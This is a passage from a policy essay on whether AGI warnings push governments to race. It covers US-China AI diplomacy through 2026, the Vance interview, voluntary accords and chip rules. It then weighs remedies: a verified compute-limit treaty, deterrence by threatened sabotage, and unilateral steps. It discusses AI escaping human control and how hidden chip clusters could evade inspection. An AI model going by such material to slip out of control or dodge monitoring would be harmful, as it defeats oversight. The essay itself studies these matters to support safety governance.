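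Another objection is that Landau-Taylor treats delay as waiting for more competent governments, which he doesn't expect to get, while many people who want to slow AI down want time for research on controlling it. That research can accumulate even while governments get worse, and warnings recruited many of the people who do it. The warnings may still have sped up AI development, but recruiting these researchers is a benefit to weigh against that.

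His prediction about Washington remains largely untested. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, which is very nearly what he expected. But the commission can't fund such a programme, and private companies were still doing the work in late 2026. Either the government hasn't decided that AI is too dangerous to leave to private companies, or it has decided that and responded in a different way.

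### From the chip controls to the Paris summit

The rivalry between the United States and China over AI began before the public warnings of 2023. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, almost two months before ChatGPT was released and more than seven months before the extinction statement. A few weeks before the restrictions, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that America must keep as large a lead as possible in some technologies.

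A defender of Landau-Taylor could answer that warnings about superintelligence are much older than 2023 and, if they helped DeepMind get started, may have contributed to China's plan. DeepMind's Go-playing program beat the Chinese champion two months before China published the plan, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee called the program's victories China's "Sputnik moment". But the warnings would then have contributed by leading to a demonstration of what AI could do, not by making anyone in Beijing afraid of losing control of it.

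Governments responded fairly cooperatively to the extinction statement. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that Britain would not rush to regulate. The next week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in which they recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and committed to research and further meetings. President Joe Biden ordered American companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests.

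In the same two weeks, Biden's administration also tightened its controls on selling chips to China. It seems to have believed both that AI was dangerous enough to need safety tests and that it was powerful enough that the US should keep its lead.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The timing followed from the election, not from a new warning or a failed treaty. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Fortune (2025) reports that scores of countries, including China, signed a pledge there to make AI safe, open and trustworthy, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

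### Vice President Vance's answer

Three months later, Vance gave the clearest public statement by a senior official of the reasoning that worries people who warn about AGI. He made it in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat at the American embassy in Rome, published as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025).

Douthat's previous guest had been Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies build superintelligence within a few years. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. Vance said he had read it. Most of his own worries were about smaller harms. He expected AI to make truck drivers more productive rather than put them out of work, but he feared that teenagers would prefer chatbots to each other and that bank accounts and satellites would stop being secure.

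Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because of the arms race with China. He asked, "if we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause", and worried that Americans could end up enslaved to an AI that China controls.

Vance doubted that the rival would stop, which reflects low perceived collective efficacy, and he treated that doubt as a reason the United States might not stop either. He said he was unsure and didn't say that it should race. He also didn't deny the danger or accuse Kokotajlo of exaggerating.

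*AI 2027* is also unlikely to have given him this view, because he had dismissed talk of safety in Paris two months before its publication. In an interview with The Blaze, he put the American lead over China at 12 months, or perhaps two years, and said that if China caught up, the United States might never regain its edge. The warning he read also included a remedy. In the scenario's other ending, the leading American project slows down to make its AI safe, and the United States later makes a deal with China. But China is close behind throughout the scenario and able to steal an American model, so a reader could easily finish it more worried about China.

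Vance also said that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped Pope Leo would. A simple explanation is that Vance was in Rome and had just met the Pope, though Janis and Mann might have seen a decision-maker handing a hard choice to someone else.

The interview could encourage people who want governments to take AGI seriously, because a vice president discussed a pause without ruling it out, though they could also be discouraged that his first concern was losing to China. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, had raised a similar concern in May 2023, when the warnings were new. He rejected a proposed six-month pause in AI development, arguing that America's adversaries wouldn't stop.

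### China's position and the talks with Washington

China's leaders say in public that they want to cooperate. China signed the declarations at Bletchley Park and Paris. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for shared AI rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In November he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

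These statements are weak evidence of restraint. A country that is behind loses little by calling for rules that would also slow the leader, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Meanwhile, China is building its own chip industry. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, China is turning to self-help in response to the chip controls, not to warnings about AGI.

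American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when Trump took office and resumed after he and Xi met in May 2026. The new round was the first on AI under his administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

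*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials defended the new talks because the United States would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese commentators suggested that the Americans wanted to talk because they feared they were falling behind. Officials from both countries discussed AI in September during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive.

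Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side has made clear which incidents would count or what each would tell the other. The two governments may also disagree on what the dialogue is called. The White House said both would use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

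US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also said that two great powers should be able to compete while leading responsibly.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither country promised to slow AI development, and EconoTimes points out that the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

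After the meeting, Bessent also said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then rejected any "globalist regulation" of it, according to *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), which adds that he has often warned that international rules could hold America back in its race with China.

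Trump, Vance and Bessent all admit some danger and cite China as a reason to carry on, but they differ about the danger. Vance was answering a question about AI that escapes control. Bessent was talking about harmful use by a rival, the kind of warning that strengthened the case for racing in the worked example. Trump did not say what he meant by bad elements.

### Four measures in late 2026

Between late September and late November 2026, governments and the United Nations responded to AI in four more ways:

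| Measure | Who agreed to it | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Six American companies | Internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, all voluntary |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| US chip rule, 19 November | Nobody; the US government imposed it | A licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |
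| UN Secretary-General's appeal, 23 November | Nobody yet | Nothing; he asked countries to develop a global framework within a year |

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes the accord as voluntary, though the White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). If auditors found that a company's precautions were poor, nothing in the accord would oblige the company to stop.

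The United States and China, the countries best placed to build AGI, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The Next Web also reports, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted his framework to include independent oversight of AI, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), but he cannot impose it.

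Only the chip rule has the force of law. Chinese companies had avoided earlier controls by renting computing power abroad, and the rule closes that gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains its terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule may slow AI development considerably, but only in China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all access to rented computing power abroad.

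The chip rule took effect on the day Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI's risks. The United States was therefore discussing shared dangers with China while making it harder for China to catch up. The rule is consistent with at least two motives: the administration may want the lead for its own sake, or it may believe that AI is safer in American hands.

### Danger and advantage in the same message

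Researchers can't test whether warnings make governments race by comparing a government that heard only about the danger of AGI with one that heard only about its advantages, because neither exists. A system that could overpower humanity would have to be extremely capable, so anyone who believes the warning also learns that AGI would be a powerful weapon or a very valuable product. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement while their companies were competing to build the technology. An official who read their names could conclude that they were frightened, that they expected to succeed, or both.

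The measures governments choose give some indication of how seriously they take the danger. A government has most reason to test its own country's models for loss of control if the danger is real, but any government that wants to stay ahead has reason to cut off a rival's supply of chips. Britain and the United States both founded institutes to test AI models in 2023, which suggests they took the danger somewhat seriously. In 2025 both dropped "Safety" from the institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names are consistent with governments having become less interested in AI escaping control and more interested in their rivals.

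A government may also test AI models to reassure voters or to help its companies sell them abroad, so these measures are only partial evidence of what the government believes.

China's 2017 AI plan and the US chip controls of 2022 came before the 2023 extinction statement, so they show that both countries would have competed over AI without it, though not that they would have competed as hard. In the same few years as the warnings, companies gained trillions of dollars in value, a war began in which drones matter a great deal, and several generations of better models were released. Any of these could explain a government's growing interest in AI.

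### Countries that cannot win

Countries with no real chance of winning the race to AGI hear the same warnings but have less to gain from racing. If State A in the worked example is certain to finish behind its rival, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 and A's trust in its rival is 0.2, then racing is worth −55 and restraint −44. A should therefore hold back and want everyone else to do the same. So if governments are calculating, the countries that cannot win should be the keenest on limits. There is no obvious reason to expect this pattern if governments are reacting to fear, because a leader's denial need not depend on her country's chance of winning.

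Governments have acted roughly as they would if they were calculating their own advantage. Britain organised the first summit, France organised the Paris Call, and the UN, which has no AI project, asked for the most. The United States, which leads in AI, has been the most hostile to international rules since 2025. China, which is behind but close enough to compete, supports rules in principle while building its own chips.

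The fit is far from perfect. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, and France used the same summit to announce about €109 billion of investment in AI. Countries that can't reach AGI first still want the jobs, and don't want to depend on foreign companies. Signing a document with no deadlines also commits a government to very little, so a long list of signatures may show only that the signatories had nothing to give up. The United States was much friendlier to joint declarations in 2023 than in 2025. It led in both years, so its chance of winning can't explain the difference, but the change of president can.

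### Fear, calculation or indifference

Besides reacting defensively or calculating, a government can be indifferent to a warning, meaning that it would have done the same without hearing it. The observations divide roughly as follows:

| Observation | Best explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| China's plan and the first US chip controls came before 2023 | Indifference | Earlier warnings had an effect through the companies they inspired |
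| Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day | Indifference | He thought the danger exaggerated, for good or bad reasons |
| Vance doubted that the US could pause, because China might not | Calculation | A view he already held about China |
| Trump called AI "almost completely good" | Unclear | Playing down the danger, sincere optimism, or salesmanship |
| Bessent called the US lead a defence against dangerous Chinese models | Calculation | Seeing the danger only in the rival's AI, as a form of denial |
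| The US and China opened talks and planned an incident channel | Calculation | A diplomatic gesture that costs neither side much |

Trump's optimism about AI is the best candidate for a defensive reaction. A president who had heard that AI might end humanity and felt he could do nothing about it might well insist that it was almost entirely good. But a president might also say this because he had never taken the idea seriously, or because his country's stock market depended on AI. Only a record of Trump's private views could show which explanation is correct.

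Bessent's remark is harder to classify than it looks in the table. He may have evidence that Chinese models are more dangerous, and the cyberattacks he mentioned do real harm. But someone who wants to keep building AI and still feel safe would find it convenient to believe that only the other side's AI is a threat.

The talks are difficult to explain as a defensive reaction. Neither government had a workable treaty to offer, so leaders who were controlling their fear rather than the danger would be expected to avoid the subject. An incident channel exists to pass on bad news, and the White House accord calls for American companies to hire auditors, who could report more of it. A government in denial would be unlikely to ask for incident reports or audits, unless it wanted to look responsible and expected the findings to be harmless.

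Between 2025 and 2026, AI became much more capable and the warnings more urgent, while Washington and Beijing still distrusted each other. Under these conditions, a government acting out of fear should become more defensive, while one weighing risks and rewards should become less eager to race. The Trump administration went from dismissing safety in Paris to audits, talks and an agreement on military AI, a small step in the second direction. It also tightened chip controls and let American companies press ahead, probably because the potential gains from AI had grown too.

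## What remedy a warning can offer, and whether to wait for one

By late 2026 neither the United States nor China had agreed to slow AI development. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. So an adviser who wants to offer the prime minister a remedy along with his warning has to describe one that no government has adopted.

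### Four questions about a remedy

A householder thinking about flood boards needs to believe that boards work and that she can fit them. A government thinking about limits on AGI has more to ask:

1. Would the agreement prevent the danger?
2. Can this state carry out its part at home?
3. Will the rival keep its part?
4. Would others notice cheating in time?

Suppose the riverside street decides to raise the bank together. The householder will want to know whether a higher bank would hold, whether she can afford her own stretch, whether her neighbours will build theirs, and whether anyone would spot a gap before the river rose. Checking for gaps makes the neighbours less likely to skimp. It also gives those who did their share time to fetch sandbags if someone else didn't.

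The main proposals do well on different questions:

| Proposal | Would it prevent the danger? | Can this state do its part? | Will the rival do its part? | Would others notice cheating in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verified halt | Probably for some years, if the limit is low enough | Yes, at a high cost | Unknown | At large sites, but perhaps not at small or hidden ones |
| Threatened sabotage | It might delay large projects | Only with good spies and hackers | It relies on the rival's fear, not its promises | Only if spies find the project |
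| Steps taken alone | No, but they reduce it or buy time | Yes | They don't depend on the rival | There is no agreement to break |

### A halt that others can check

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose founder and president co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty could last for decades.

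The treaty measures the training of an AI model in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times that limit to train. People could keep using existing AI models.

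To enforce the limit, governments would find the AI chips already in use, track new ones from the factory, and send inspectors to monitor what the chips were doing. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty would also ban some research. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same level after four years with about an eightieth of the computation, so a limit on computation alone would allow more capable systems every year. Progress can also come in jumps: Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, equalled about two years of ordinary progress.

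Nobody knows how much computation would produce an uncontrollable system, so nobody can be sure that a given limit on training is low enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that would ban training above some level of computation. One sets the limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because a limit that is too high could be fatal. The figure gives states a definite line to keep to, but a government that doubts it may see little harm in going slightly over.

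A government could carry out its part at home if it accepted the drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Some voters might accept this. An October 2026 poll, quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. But the poll didn't measure what they would give up to slow it down. President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he thinks it would help China catch up, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

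China may have the opposite worry. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A halt that American leaders see as surrender can therefore look to Chinese leaders like a way to keep them behind. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. This might work, since China would then gain something by signing. It might also convince Chinese leaders that America wants supremacy, and that they need their own chips more than a treaty.

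### What inspectors could find today

Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking such a treaty into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible. If inspectors can't tell what a known data centre is doing, they can have its power cut off. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

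Hidden chips are the weak point of a ban on training runs, because a satellite can pick out a large data centre by its cooling equipment, but smaller sites look ordinary. The table below describes each site and roughly estimates how long it would take to complete a banned training run if every chip performed 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half an H100's top speed.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | What a satellite might see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
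|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 600 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 3 weeks | 60 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers, which are unusual on so small a building | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant | 6 hours | 8 months |

If the limit is 10^24 operations, a site with 10,000 chips could exceed it in a weekend, so inspectors would have to find the chips before training began. If the danger starts at 10^27, inspectors would have much longer, because small sites would be too slow to matter and large ones would be visible for months. But this margin shrinks as training methods improve. If they keep improving threefold a year, training that takes 10^27 operations now will take 10^24 in a little over six years.

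These descriptions assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal. Public researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may already know more.

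Better verification tools are coming slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips at once, but that most other methods needed years of research. One of the more promising methods is to restrict the data links between groups of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but can't train a large model together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods and found that those a treaty most needs are the least developed. For example, it estimated that chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

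In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes a small group of engineers working on some of these problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world, as evidence of what the chips have been doing. The method doesn't help find undeclared chips.

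Bans on research are harder to check than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the inventions behind two well-known models were developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Inspectors might do better by watching people. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at a larger scale, and only thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to push the field forward. Governments could question these researchers and reward informants. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Watching people would become less useful if AI systems did most of the research, since anyone can copy an AI and run it in secret.

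A treaty is possible without the missing tools, but it would be more expensive. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because checking that a building is switched off is much easier than checking what its chips are computing. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

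States can also limit a treaty to activities they can detect. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests differed in early 1963 only on the number of inspections allowed each year. The Americans wanted about seven, and the Soviets offered two or three. They never agreed on a number, so that summer they banned only the tests that each could detect from a distance, and testing continued underground. A treaty on AI that covered only very large data centres would be easier to agree on for the same reason, but it would leave smaller ones uncovered.

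### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI company Scale. They reason that a rival's attempt to dominate through AI threatens a state whether the attempt succeeds or the AI escapes control, so the state will sabotage the project before it is finished. If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain by trying to dominate.

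They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project, and could then escalate to secretly corrupting its training runs, openly launching cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply, and finally bombing them. To keep this from accidentally turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities, and admit inspectors so that nobody attacks a harmless data centre.

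This might appeal to a prime minister who thinks her rival would cheat on any treaty, because she need only believe that the rival fears sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt partly because they expect it to be "toothless" without verification, since each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret.

But sabotage needs verification too. A government can't attack a data centre that its spies haven't found, and it has to decide when ordinary progress has become a bid for dominance. A dangerous training run is harder to recognise than a missile launch, because it may look much like the last run and take place in a data centre that also serves millions of customers. If the government waits too long, the AI may escape control first, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial product.

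Used as a warning, the proposal increases both the threat and the hope of a remedy. The prime minister learns that AGI could escape control and that foreign governments may attack her data centres. She might slow down, but she might also hide the project and hurry to finish it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a large data centre would take years longer and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that spies and hackers could still reach it. These obstacles should discourage her from hiding the project if she has considered them.

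### What a state can do alone

A state that stops alone gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments related to a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examines. Even if these commitments are sincere, they don't bind the companies' Chinese competitors.

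Other steps are useful even if no rival copies them. A government can make companies guard their models against theft, protect employees who report dangerous projects, and keep a register of where large numbers of chips are held. It can put permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher and Thiergart point out that many of the tools for checking a treaty also work for enforcing domestic law, so a government could try them at home first.

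These steps suit a frightened prime minister because she can order most of them herself. A government could also use them to make racing look respectable. Guarding models from theft makes it less likely that a reckless group will get one, but it also protects a national lead. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making chips domestically and using AI in weapons alongside their safety measures, and a government could easily adopt only the parts that make it stronger.

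### When people dislike the remedy

A remedy can be effective and still make a warning less persuasive. In four studies, three on the environment and one on crime, Campbell and Kay (*Solution Aversion*, 2014) found that people are more likely to doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed solution.

In one of them, Americans read the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, followed by one of two remedies. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise as much as the statement said. When the remedy relied on the free market, 55% did. The crime study found a similar effect among supporters of gun control, so the effect is not limited to conservatives. Troy Campbell explained in *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (Duke University, 2014) that "the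 cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

Solution aversion complicates the advice to include a remedy. Witte's model predicts that people will accept a danger more readily if they believe the remedy will work. Campbell and Kay's results suggest that they must also find the remedy acceptable. A prime minister who has spent her career defending national sovereignty may be told that AGI could destroy her country, and that the remedy is a treaty that would let Chinese inspectors into its data centres and make some research a crime. She could avoid that remedy by deciding that the danger is exaggerated, and she would have more reason to do so if she were confident that the treaty would happen.

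Solution aversion would also confound the test for defensiveness in which sceptical officials are given a convincing plan. If they then rated the danger lower, it might be because they disliked the plan, not because they thought it would fail. The test would need at least two plans that are equally effective but require different sacrifices.

The effect might also help explain why some warnings are popular. A nationalist has no motive to doubt a warning that China's AGI is dangerous, because he can conclude from it that his own country must build AGI first, which he already wanted.

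Campbell and Kay studied ordinary Americans and domestic policies, so applying their result to governments and sovereignty is a guess. If it is right, an adviser should make clear that accepting the danger doesn't commit the prime minister to any particular treaty, and should describe more than one remedy where more than one might work. The limits a treaty places on sovereignty can also be negotiated. In a treaty between two rivals, she would admit the other side's inspectors to her data centres in exchange for sending her own into theirs. But an adviser who recommended a painless measure instead of an effective treaty, to keep her listening, would be misleading her about how bad the problem is.

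### Whether to warn before a remedy is ready

Some people would hold back warnings about AGI, or soften them, until there is a credible remedy. Landau-Taylor comes close to this view when he tells people without a workable proposal to improve public institutions instead. The best reason for waiting is that the effects of alarm are hard to reverse. A prime minister who believes AGI will decide everything may already have a national project, with thousands of employees and a minister to defend it, by the time somebody has worked out how to inspect data centres.

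Waiting for a remedy makes sense only if a warning without one is worse than silence, and the persuasion experiments mostly suggest the opposite. Governments have also heard about AGI for years, so if careful advisers say nothing, the prime minister will learn about it from companies that want to sell it and generals who want to use it. The wait could also be long. Secure counters on chips may be more than five years away, while Scher expects AI systems to do much more of AI research within the next several years. By then the treaty might be harder to enforce than it is now.

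Softening a warning can do more harm than giving it in full. In the worked example of two states deciding whether to race, a higher risk of catastrophe made racing less attractive. An adviser who plays down the risk but still describes AGI as enormously powerful removes some of the prime minister's reasons not to race but none of the reasons to race.

Others would warn now because people build remedies only after they are alarmed. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, but they believe it would if world leaders understood the danger. History partly supports them, since both the plan for international control of atomic energy and the campaign against nuclear tests followed public alarm. But the plan failed, and the 1987 treaty took more than fear, so alarm seems to produce proposals more reliably than signed agreements.

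Scher and Thiergart suggest that good verification can also come first, acting as "a catalyst for international agreements". Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, similarly argue that verification could widen the scope for the United States and China to cooperate. These views are compatible, since there might first be enough alarm to get the engineers funded, and their tools might then make a treaty seem possible to leaders who had dismissed it.

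There is also a moral argument for warning governments, which doesn't depend on the effects of alarm. The prime minister is responsible for the people who would die in a catastrophe, and she can't decide what to do about a danger that her adviser has kept from her. Doctors tell patients even about illnesses they can't cure, though a patient who takes the news badly doesn't endanger everyone else, as a government could by starting a race to build AGI. Strong evidence that telling governments about AGI would cause the catastrophe might justify keeping quiet. The evidence is nowhere near that strong, so it is a reason to choose words carefully, for example by saying that the country's own AGI would be dangerous too.

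A third group would always pair the warning with a specific first step. The tetanus experiment, in which a specific plan helped, gives this some support. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, beginning with measures that increase openness and trust. Some possible first steps are already planned. The United States and China plan to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Their incident channel still had no start date in November, so an adviser could press for one.

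An adviser who must always offer a remedy with a warning will be tempted to make a weak remedy sound strong. For instance, the agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI would sound good in a briefing, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

Overselling a remedy can calm people too soon, as the test ban did in 1963. It can also lead a state to stop while its rival continues in secret. In the worked example with a 50% risk of catastrophe, a state that sets its trust in its rival at 0.5 will hold back, but if the rival deserves only 0.2, the state would have done better by its own reckoning to race. When the cheating comes to light, people will be less receptive to the adviser's next proposal, even if it is a good one.

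All three approaches can lead people to overstate a remedy. People who are waiting for a credible remedy have a motive to declare one credible so that they can speak. People who warn at once implicitly make a hopeful claim about a remedy when they assume that leaders will agree once they understand the danger. People who insist on offering a first step have to find one for every warning.

The most defensible course is for an adviser to warn now, offer a useful first step if there is one, and say plainly how little that step would achieve by itself. If there is no useful step, the adviser should still give the warning and say who is looking for a remedy. This is less persuasive than a confident promise, but a prime minister who hears a proposal's weaknesses from her adviser is less likely to feel deceived when the adviser's opponents point them out.

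### One warning, rewritten

A version of the adviser's short briefing that answers the four questions might go like this:

> Several companies may build AGI within a few years. Nobody, including our own engineers, knows how to keep such a system under control. If one escapes, it could ruin every country, whoever built it. An agreement to stop training larger systems would reduce the danger. I can't tell you exactly how large is too large, so we would have to set the limit low, and better methods would weaken the limit within a few years unless we also restricted some research. We could keep to such an agreement, though it would cost our companies a great deal and we would have to let foreign inspectors into our data centres. I don't know whether our rivals would keep to it. An escaped AGI would threaten them as much as us, which gives them a reason to, but they won't sign anything that keeps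 them behind for good, and so far they haven't agreed to any limit. If they cheated, we would probably notice a site with more than ten thousand advanced chips, unless they had worked hard to hide it. We would probably miss a site a tenth of that size. Today's inspection methods work best on data centres that are switched off, and the tools that would let us safely leave them running need several more years. I am asking you to agree this month to a trial in which we open one of our data centres to foreign inspectors and invite our rivals to open one of theirs. The trial won't make us safe, and they may refuse. If they accept, we will know within a year how much inspectors can see, and you can decide about a treaty then. In the meantime, I ask you not to assume that we would be safe if we built AGI first.
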